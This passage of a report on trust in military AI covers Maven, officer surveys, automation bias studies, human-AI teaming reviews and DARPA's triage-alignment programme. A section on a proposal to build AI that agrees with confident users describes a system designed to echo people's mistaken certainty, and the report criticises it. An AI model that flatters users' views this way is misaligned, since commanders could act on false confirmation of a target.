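| Communication and documentation | Do the people who need my records get them? | None |
| Falsifiability and feedback loops | Could anyone show that the system was wrong? Does its output affect the data it learns from? | Developers |
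| Explainability and safe AI | Can people interpret the system, and is someone monitoring it? | None |
| Politics of technology | Do I understand the non-technical side of this work, and what am I doing to earn trust? | Developers |
| Emergency response | What happens when the system goes wrong, and whom can I talk to freely? | Developers and integrators |

Müller and colleagues based the ratings on their experience advising mathematicians and AI experts, and the paper offers no data showing that projects that follow the list do better. Still, the pattern is plausible. In the three areas where users score worst, they ask whether they can understand the output, use it well and tell what the system is trying to do. A soldier could learn these things from 90 days with a prototype and an engineer.

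Falsifiability also helps explain why participation worked as well as it did at Scarlet Dragon. On a training range, someone can check the system's answer by walking over and looking at the tank. Soldiers' feedback improves a system much less reliably when nobody can find out whether its advice was right.

### Whether taking part justifies trust

A soldier who has seen an algorithm fail in bad weather, and then seen the repaired version succeed in the same weather, has good evidence about how that function performs in those conditions. Participation can also make people more selective about when to rely on a system. The operators who came to accept Maven's algorithms still switched them off when accuracy dropped, as calibrated trust requires.

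Taking part can also raise trust without providing any such evidence. *The Shape of Agency* (2024) describes a civilian project in which researchers helped to design an AI tool for analysing interviews and similar material. Three of them were reluctant to work with AI at first but much more open to it after a design session. The tool was still a prototype, so a record of good results can't have changed their minds. They had learned how they might use it, and that it was not going to replace them. This may be a good reason to try a tool, but it isn't evidence of how often the tool is right. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (2021), participants in a mock exercise in training self-driving cars felt more comfortable with the systems whose training data they had labelled precisely, and expected more of them.

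Involving users in a system can lower their trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs with boxes drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 photographs, but presented them as the work of software. For some participants accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, for others it fell by the same amount, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. Some people could correct the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections. Others only marked each result as right or wrong. The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved.

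The same team tried to find out why in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). In their first experiment, it made no difference whether people believed the system was learning from them. Making detailed corrections was enough to lower their trust, perhaps because it is hard to redraw a box without dwelling on the mistake. In two further experiments, the software identified the topic of a text and people adjusted its list of the most relevant words, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. These adjustments did not affect trust. People in every group thought the software was getting more accurate, although its accuracy had not changed. With the photographs, people in every group had thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy was also constant.

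If these results carry over to the military, soldiers who spend their days correcting tank detections might come to underrate the software, while staff officers who use a planning tool might see improvement that isn't there. It is far from certain that they do, because the people in the 2020 experiment were online workers who spent about 14 minutes on the task, whereas some soldiers at Scarlet Dragon worked with the same engineers repeatedly. Still, it seems safe to conclude that involvement and accuracy can each affect trust separately, so a participant's confidence is not a reliable measure of how good the system is.

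No published study appears to compare soldiers who helped design a military AI system with soldiers who did not. The Army could run one fairly cheaply. It could give officers from the 18th Airborne Corps, and officers from a unit that received Maven later, the same set of recommendations, including some the organisers know to be wrong. The two groups would need similar amounts of practice with the software, because otherwise practice alone might explain any difference. If the 18th's officers rejected more of the wrong recommendations and accepted more of the right ones, taking part in the design would have improved their judgement. If they accepted more of both, it would only have made them more loyal to the system.

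### The people who inherit the system

Most people who use Maven had no part in designing it. By Harper's figures, about half of all users joined in 2026, more than five years after Scarlet Dragon began. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland had also signed a contract for Maven by the end of November. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that, in her opinion, Maven is growing "because people like it" (*DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The soldiers in Probasco's study had grounds for their opinion because they had watched the system fail and improve, but someone who has just finished a training course does not have that experience.

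New users may also find that the system fits them badly. V Corps, another US Army corps, used Maven in early 2026 in a simulated defence of NATO's eastern flank. Major Jeffrey Wilson, one of its analysts, says in *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) that AI tools need definitions, instructions and data that reflect how a unit operates. Without them, the unit risks "outputs that are inconsistent or not actionable". So V Corps can't rely on the 18th Airborne Corps to have done this work for it. The better Maven fits one corps's habits, the more another may have to change, and a Polish headquarters will presumably have to change more than an American one.

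Even the original participants are working with a new system. According to CSIS, Maven now includes assistants built on large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language and can help analysts develop courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude initially powered these features, but in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for the department, and Anthropic challenged the order in court. A soldier who learned in 2023 how bad weather affects image recognition would not know from that what a language model gets wrong, and experience with one language model may not apply to its replacement.

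In the March 2026 memo on making Maven a permanent programme, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop. These would give later users grounds for trust that participation in the design cannot. But Feinberg also wanted the transition finished by the end of September, and told officials to adjust the timeline of any transition task that would delay delivery of Maven to the troops. That instruction could give officials a reason to postpone a test that threatened to delay delivery.

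Participants can pass on some of what they learn if someone writes it down. Probasco notes that in 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general praised the Maven team's contract management but recommended that the team document its processes so that others could learn from them. The same advice applies to failures. The most useful thing the 18th Airborne Corps could give V Corps or the Polish army is a list of the conditions in which its soldiers switched the algorithms off, with the software version they were using at the time, though it is not clear that such a list exists.

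## What makes officers say they trust an AI system

Researchers have asked officers what would make them trust AI. Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran the most detailed study there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. Most of the officers in the study were between 36 and 55, and future US generals and admirals will come from people like them.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random, to learn which priorities officers would give up for others. Asking officers directly whether accuracy, human control and civilian lives matter to them would not show this, because they would probably say yes to all three.

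### Rating invented systems

Lushenko asked every officer to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a "peer adversary", meaning a country of similar strength. Each officer then rated their trust in nine systems, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The survey described each system by nine features, each chosen at random from a short list.

Because every feature is random, the systems with maximum precision have, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and regulations as those with moderate precision. If officers rate the more precise systems higher, the cause is either precision or chance, and chance matters less as the number of ratings grows. According to Lushenko's article for West Point's Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave over 800 ratings. Lushenko also showed each officer one system twice, before and after the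 others, and the two answers matched 87% of the time.

The middle column below describes one system an officer might have seen. The right-hand column gives average trust across all systems with a given feature, after Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | A possible system | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Aircraft | No clear difference between ground, air and space |
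| Purpose | Strikes | .68 for collecting intelligence, .66 for protection, lower for strikes |
| Precision | Substantial | .59 moderate, .62 substantial, .70 maximum |
| Control | Fully autonomous | .68 shared between human and machine, .59 fully autonomous |
| Civilian casualties | 20–22 | .47 at the highest number |
| US soldiers saved | 200–220 | .58 at the lowest number |
| Contribution to the mission | High | .67 when high |
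| Regulation | None | .67 international, .66 American |
| Who else has adopted it | China | No clear difference between countries |

Civilian casualties had the largest effect, lowering trust by .31 from the lowest number to the highest. This implies average trust of about .78 for systems that harmed two civilians or fewer. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by .11, and going from shared control to full autonomy lowered it by .09.

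The size of an effect depends on how far apart the options are, so this result does not mean that officers care nearly three times as much about civilians as about precision. One officer mentioned systems that caused 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, so the casualty figures covered a huge range, whereas precision only went from "moderate" to "maximum". If some systems had been wrong half the time, precision might have mattered much more. The same officer distrusted any system that would cause that many casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

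More human control did not always make officers trust a system more. They trusted systems that shared control with a person more than manually operated ones, and trusted fully autonomous systems least. They were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable, but precision and accuracy are different measures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and that the software classifies 95% of the launchers and 95% of the other vehicles correctly. It is 95% accurate, but it flags 19 launchers and 49 harmless vehicles, so most of the vehicles it flags are harmless. 95% precision, in the sense that 19 out of 20 flagged vehicles really are launchers, is a far stricter standard. An officer who has not decided which standard they want could easily accept a vendor's system that meets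 the wrong one.

Lushenko emphasises that international regulation raised trust by about .09 compared with no regulation. But American regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The ratings therefore show that officers want some regulation, while the evidence that they want it to be international comes mostly from a few comments.

Adoption by China or Russia had no clear effect on officers' trust. One officer worried that if China had the technology, it might also have found ways to counter it. Others might have trusted the technology more because they thought the United States needed whatever China had. We can't tell from the averages whether such views cancelled out or whether most officers ignored whether China or Russia had adopted the technology.

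The officers' ratings are less sceptical than Lushenko's account of them or many of their own comments. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but only the systems with the most civilian casualties scored below .5, the middle of the scale. Fully autonomous systems averaged .59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale. These officers seem to have been cautiously willing to trust AI unless it harmed a lot of civilians.

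The officers' criteria are mostly sensible, since a system that hits the right targets and spares civilians deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But the survey gave them the system's properties, such as "maximum precision", as facts. In a real headquarters, an officer has to decide whether to believe someone's claim that a system is precise, and nobody knows how many civilians it will harm until after it has been used. A developer could use these results to decide what to build or merely what to claim, and the experiment doesn't show whether officers could tell the difference.

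### A question about the battlefield

Lushenko describes the study as one of trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", such as advising leaders in a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that the Army was already using in a large war, with a platform, a purpose such as strikes, and a casualty count. Software that advises a president on whether to escalate has no platform and saves no fixed number of soldiers. The Modern War Institute article describes the same experiment as a study of trust in working with machines "on the battlefield", which fits the questions much better.

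Lushenko argues that the results probably carry over to strategic decisions, because senior officers connect battlefield tactics to strategy and may judge AI by similar standards in both. That is possible, but another of Lushenko's experiments counts against it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that officers at the same two colleges trusted AI to different degrees depending on whether it made tactical or strategic decisions. Lushenko suggests that anyone who doubts the link could repeat the conjoint experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

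The finding about Congress is weaker still. Officers who thought that Congress should approve military AI trusted the systems more, by .14, and Lushenko concludes that congressional authorisation increases trust. But Lushenko asked for the officers' views on congressional approval after they had rated the systems, and did not include it among the nine random features, so the officers who favoured it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result is also significant only at p < .10, a looser threshold than usual.

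The 2023 experiment shows that this kind of link can be misleading about what would increase trust. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forces the United States to adopt it too were more trusting of AI. But in the conjoint experiment, which randomly assigned officers to read that China or Russia had the technology, this information made no clear difference to their trust.

Lushenko also points out that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a real crisis, and that some of the random combinations were odd, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. The survey used a convenience sample, which doesn't represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. The survey is also old for this subject. In October 2023 most of Maven's present users did not yet have access to it, and officers who have since used it every day might answer differently.

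### Cadets, British officers and air controllers

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 American cadets training to become officers. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko doesn't attribute this to naive optimism. Accepting lower accuracy might be a reasonable trade-off, since a mediocre system can be worth having if the alternative is losing, although cadets have not yet had to answer for a strike on the wrong building.

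*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) also studied cadets' trust. According to Lushenko, it found that cadets do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, an Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed whether older officers should defer to people who grew up with computers. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, thought not, because people who are used to a technology may have stopped noticing its flaws. Lushenko said the research showed that cadets could be trained to trust AI that directs soldiers in battle about as much as they now trust AI for strategy. If so, a cadet's high trust rating may reflect training rather than the system's quality.

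There is very little evidence of this kind from outside the United States. Lushenko cites a British study as showing that senior British officers judge AI by largely similar factors. But that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push people's bodies or minds beyond their normal limits. It held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy and human dignity. Some of the principles, such as transparency and respect for international law, matter for AI too, but a soldier deciding whether to accept a brain implant has different worries from a commander deciding whether to trust an AI system's output. The Modern War Institute article mentions research on Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes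 to AI, but says it is more descriptive than experimental and does not specifically address trust in working with machines. No British or NATO counterpart to the war college experiment appears to exist.

The closest earlier research concerns drones. In a survey experiment they described in War on the Rocks, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked the American soldiers and airmen who call in air strikes to support ground troops whether they preferred aircraft with or without a pilot aboard in various scenarios. They interviewed and surveyed hundreds of people, according to the US Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*. According to Lushenko's summary of their 2019 paper, soldiers favoured aircraft with pilots aboard when troops were under fire.

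*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) criticised the research, which had concluded that a pilot overhead gives troops a "warm fuzzy" feeling that a drone can't. Senior drone pilots also objected, in another War on the Rocks article. They had taken part in hundreds of strikes with the kind of controllers surveyed, and said the findings did not match the trust they had seen. Their experience is valuable evidence, but they had mostly seen controllers who were already working with a drone, and a controller who badly needs a strike has little reason to tell the drone's pilot that they would have preferred a jet. The survey let controllers choose freely between the two kinds of aircraft, which they may rarely be able to do in battle. Records of what controllers requested when both were available would be better evidence than the survey or the pilots' accounts.

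*Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepted that the research had found real limitations in the drones of the time but predicted that troops would learn to trust them. Schneider and Macdonald had been more pessimistic, writing that "building better drones will not solve this problem". If they were right, distrust can persist even when performance improves, whereas a persuasive demonstration can raise trust without any improvement in performance.

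The drone research was not about AI. The controllers doubted an aircraft that a person was flying remotely from somewhere safe. But the research does cover how trust changes when the lives of nearby troops are at stake, which the war college survey leaves out. Commanders and the soldiers they send into danger might rate the same system quite differently.

### Supporting systems they do not trust

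In the 2023 experiment, Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read about a different kind of military AI, used for either battlefield tactics or strategy and supervised by either humans or machines. The fifth group read a version without these details. Every officer then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 to 5.

Officers had the least trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine supervision. Their trust was 18.8% lower than in the fifth group, and their support was 18.3% lower. When humans supervised the strategic AI, trust was 10.5% lower. Trust and support moved together in these comparisons.

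Officers supported AI that makes tactical decisions under machine supervision more than any of the other three kinds, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this kind "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine makes the decisions and people carry them out.

Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept AI because the Army's and Navy's plans for future wars depend on it. In the podcast, he said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders call the technology game-changing.

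Officers may also support a system they don't trust because they think the alternatives are worse. A general might doubt that a machine will direct a platoon well and still want the Army to adopt it, because he expects the enemy's machines to be faster than any human staff. Readers can't tell from the survey which officers reasoned this way and which were going along with their superiors. The difference matters to a minister because officers who have weighed the risks can explain what they are and when to stop, while those who feel obliged to agree may keep quiet about them.

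Senior officers' support for a system is poor evidence that they trust it, let alone that it works. A minister who hears that the generals are in favour might assume they trust the product, when they may only believe that the Army needs something like it. It would be better to ask the officers separate questions about whether they want the system, how often they expect it to be wrong, and what they would refuse to use it for.

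*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study, comes closer than a survey of support to measuring whether military personnel would approve a strike. Its researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the AI system rather than a human intelligence officer. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

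The team interprets this as aversion to algorithms and found no sign of automation bias. The result is evidence against soldiers automatically deferring to a machine. But preferring the human source is a mistake only if the AI's information is just as good, and comparing approval rates does not establish that.

The result also seems hard to reconcile with press reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in about 20 seconds. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Both the result and the reports could be accurate, since people in an experiment have no queue of targets and no superior asking why they are slow. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

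Another reader, summarising the paper's results, noted that people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Anger can evidently raise approval without changing what people think of the software, so a high approval rate measures trust no better than a survey does.

### From stated trust to use and reliability

Officers' opinions of a hypothetical system give some indication of whether they would welcome a real one, but not of how they would use it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that put people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did, instead of relying on surveys alone. The findings suggest that people may not always consider the data an AI system gives them, although most researchers in the field assume they will. An officer could therefore sincerely rate a system 4 out of 5 and then ignore it.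 Experiments that record whether people change their answers after receiving advice, such as one with West Point cadets, test this more directly.

Surveys provide even less evidence about whether a system is reliable. Adam Henschke, the third speaker in the Army War College podcast, pointed out that a system might deserve more trust than it gets, or far less. The war college results could not show which, because the systems did not exist.

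Surveys would be more useful if they asked about real systems. A force could ask Maven's users how often they think it identifies objects correctly in clear and bad weather, then compare their answers with its test results. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests reported in 2024. Users who guessed 90% would be overconfident, regardless of how they had rated their trust, and their commanders would know to correct that estimate.

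## Whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong

An operator can err by following a decision-support system's recommendation when it is wrong (automation bias) or rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Automation bias also includes failing to act because the system gave no alert, which is harder to count because there is no recommendation to follow or reject.

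In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong. The operator accepts 90% of the wrong ones and 98% of the right ones.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **950 right recommendations** | 931 | 19 |
| **50 wrong recommendations** | 45 | 5 |

The operator lets 45 errors through and discards 19 good recommendations. Always following the software would let 50 errors through and discard no good recommendations. The operator's check therefore prevents five errors but loses 19 good recommendations, which is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation is at least about four times as bad as ignoring a right one. That is probably true when deciding whether to bomb a building, but probably not when choosing which truck to service next.

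This operator approved 976 of 1,000 recommendations. Someone who approved the same number at random would have let through about 49 errors and discarded about 23 good recommendations, which is hardly any worse, and the total in the approval logs would be the same. A well-calibrated operator accepts a much higher share of right advice than of wrong advice, but this operator's two acceptance rates are only eight percentage points apart. Measuring that gap requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

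### Cadets and the public

In an experiment, researchers can tell whether people followed right or wrong advice because they decide which advice is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. An adviser then usually gave its own answer, and the cadet could keep the first answer or switch.

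The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether it supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

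In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, it changed cadets' answers 8.3% of the time and the public's 18.2% of the time, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

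The 45% figure is more of a problem. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice whenever they kept their first answer, and the totals seem to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", was advised "friendly" and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

The advice should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds of this kind, or 258, and they kept their first answer in 229 of those 258. If they were right unaided as often as in the practice rounds (77%), they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 229 and rejected a correction they needed in the other 30. By this rough calculation, they would have accepted about half of the 59 corrections they needed and only a tenth of the advice that would have misled them. That is decent calibration, and better than the published figures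 suggest. The matching 45% figures for cadets and the public don't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

Cadets also switched little more than half as often as the public overall. This matters because someone who never switched would show no automation bias by this measure, even while ignoring every useful correction. The cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public did, so their stated trust would have been a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

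One sentence about testing nearly doubled cadets' reliance on the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not, whereas the public's rate barely changed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to cadets. Kahn and colleagues take these results as a sign that cadets respond to evidence that would justify confidence. Taking testing seriously is a good habit, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because chance decided when each was right.

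### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. One survey covered cadets at a single American academy, and the other covered the public in nine countries. Cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less.

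The gap between cadets and online survey respondents remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes to AI and background in AI. None of those factors significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. They may have paid more attention than the people filling in the survey online.

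The experiment could not measure missed alerts, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Missed alerts could be the more common problem in a headquarters, since nobody has a reason to look at a building the software did not flag.

Whether people more often trust AI too much or too little varies between studies. The West Point cadets more often trusted it too little, but *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports the opposite among doctors using an agentic system, meaning one that works through many steps and chooses its own tools. The doctors over-relied on a wrong answer in 49 cases and distrusted a right one in only five. They counted as trusting an answer only if they gave it the top rank for reliance, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the cadets'.

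### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 young people came from the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more discerning.

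The switching rates fit that prediction. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice in about 20% of cases. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. But three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index of AI background, so the fall to 16% is based on relatively few people.

Switching to the AI's advice was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. The best evidence that knowledge of AI helps comes from people who did badly in the practice rounds. Among them, those with little background in AI corrected an error in only about half of their switches, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI might make them more willing to follow a system before it makes them better at noticing errors.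 The West Point analysis found no effect of AI background, but it tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that information about testing mattered less to people with below-average trust in AI. Those with above-average trust switched substantially more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested. Even an excellent test report may therefore do little to persuade a sceptical commander.

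### Soldiers with real equipment

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure calibrated trust among 114 American soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop wargame to live fire. The systems were mainly armed drones and armed four-legged robots. The study was part of the work of a Pentagon centre set up in 2023 to measure whether people's trust in AI is calibrated.

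The team wrote a questionnaire for soldiers because existing ones came mostly from research on civilians and inexperienced troops. Respondents chose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. Their answers fell into four statistical groups. Three made sense and covered whether the device followed the mission plan, how dangerous it was and how it compared with a soldier. In the fourth, positive questions about trust counted negatively. The team concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and blamed some confusing questions.

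One live-fire event had a better design. Three groups of soldiers used a drone that performed better for some groups than for others, so the researchers could have seen whether trust followed performance, but the event ended when all three drones broke. At another event, the armed robot malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably call the broken drones "an important data point on Soldier trust", but they are little help in judging whether soldiers' trust matched the drones' performance.

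Trust is hard to measure outside the military too. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* notes that researchers have measured it with surveys, skin responses, eye movements and records of use, and that there is little agreement among these measures. Counting how often people accept or reject advice that is right or wrong avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to say how they feel.

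### What changes how people use advice

General education about AI may matter less than learning how often a particular system is right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to hand over a task if they believed the AI would get it right, while their general AI literacy had no reliable effect.

Practice with a good system can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with those whose accuracy varied. In the invented example, an operator would see 19 good recommendations for every bad one and might well stop checking them. Trainers could insert wrong recommendations into exercises and tell operators afterwards which ones they missed.

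Many systems display a confidence score beside each recommendation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Even an accurate score helps only if the operator would act differently at 60% than at 90%, such as by asking for another drone pass, and has time to do so.

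Feedback helps people learn when a system is wrong, but in war it is often late or missing. The people identifying aircraft learned at once whether each practice answer was right, whereas a commander may not find out for weeks, if ever, who was in a building. Several systems may also have contributed to the decision. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) recreates this problem in a game with one AI for defence and another for attack. Players have 30 seconds per decision and learn the results later, so they have to work out which AI led to a bad result.

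Workload and time pressure affect whether people can check advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers about three or four percentage points more often. Those rounds both hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. It is also sensible to rely more on an adviser when you can't see properly, if the adviser can see better.

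Pressure can lead people to reject correct information or accept false information. The crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data before shooting down an airliner in 1988, while Patriot missile crews acted on false identifications in 2003. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check each target in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, a stricter confidence threshold would have changed the outcomes more than giving operators extra time.

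### When a person makes the system worse

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by statistical convention. The combination did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Ministers often say that a human will check the AI, and assume that the two together will do better than either alone, but these averages don't support that assumption.

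The average hides a large difference. If people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both. If the AI was better, adding people made it worse. One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

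Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds notices when the software confuses two species. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling software that classifies reviews.

In the US military tests reported in 2024, Maven was less accurate than human analysts, just as the software in the bird example was less accurate than people, so human review probably helped. But image recognition has improved since then, and if the software is now more accurate than the analysts, the same review could make identification less accurate. A force can find out whether review helps only by testing the AI alone, the analysts alone and both together on the same images.

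The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and combine their results. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Many of the models tested must also be well behind current ones, because peer review takes time.

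These results are a weak argument for removing people from decisions about killing. Most experiments keep conditions fairly stable, while an enemy looks for conditions in which the software fails. A person who usually adds nothing to the software's accuracy might still notice such a failure. Someone also has to be accountable for the strike. But a general who keeps a person in the process for these reasons shouldn't also promise better accuracy without measuring it.

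Dividing the work may be better than having a person check all of it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the 2026 data, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. In targeting, for example, the work could be divided by having software search hours of video for launchers while an analyst checks whether civilians have moved in nearby.

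### Trusting a system that agrees with you

People are more inclined to trust an adviser who agrees with them, which creates a problem for anyone designing a system to correct their mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people ignore the AI when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often it agreed with them when they felt sure.

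Suppose that an operator who feels unsure is wrong 40% of the time, while the AI is wrong in only 10% of the same cases. Suppose also that if the AI contradicts the operator in 20% of the cases where the operator feels sure, the operator follows it in only 80% of the unsure cases. The error rate in the unsure cases is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. If the AI never contradicted the operator when the operator felt sure, the operator would always follow it when unsure, and that error rate would fall to 10%, even if the operator's confidence was often misplaced.

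Amin and colleagues therefore propose using two models. One imitates the user when the user is likely to feel sure, and the other is designed to be accurate in the remaining cases. In tests with simulated users based on real data about people's accuracy and confidence, this raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI.

Designing software to agree with confident people is a clever solution, but it should alarm a commander. Someone who was wrongly sure that a building was a target would find that the software agreed. This does no harm in the model, because confident people ignore advice anyway. A real commander might become even more certain, or tell a superior that the AI had confirmed the target.

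### In the Moment

DARPA's *In the Moment* programme studies the related idea that people will delegate more readily to a system that decides as they would. It began with battlefield triage, in which a medic has more casualties than they can treat at once and experts disagree about whom to help first. Turek (2024), writing as a DARPA official, describes the trust that the programme studies as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithmic system. DARPA (2022) planned a blind test in which medical professionals would see decisions by a person, an ordinary AI and an AI matched to human preferences, then say which of the three they would delegate to.

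The programme first measures how a medic makes hard choices. The attributes include how far the medic favours members of their own unit or casualties who were not to blame for the situation, protects their own safety, or searches for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a language model then rates how strongly each possible decision expresses each attribute, and that a formula picks the decision closest to the target profile.

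An AI's settings can change which patient it chooses to treat first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the patients include a thief and someone who tried to stop the thief. When the setting for rewarding moral conduct was high, the AI chose to treat the second person first because they had more "moral merit".

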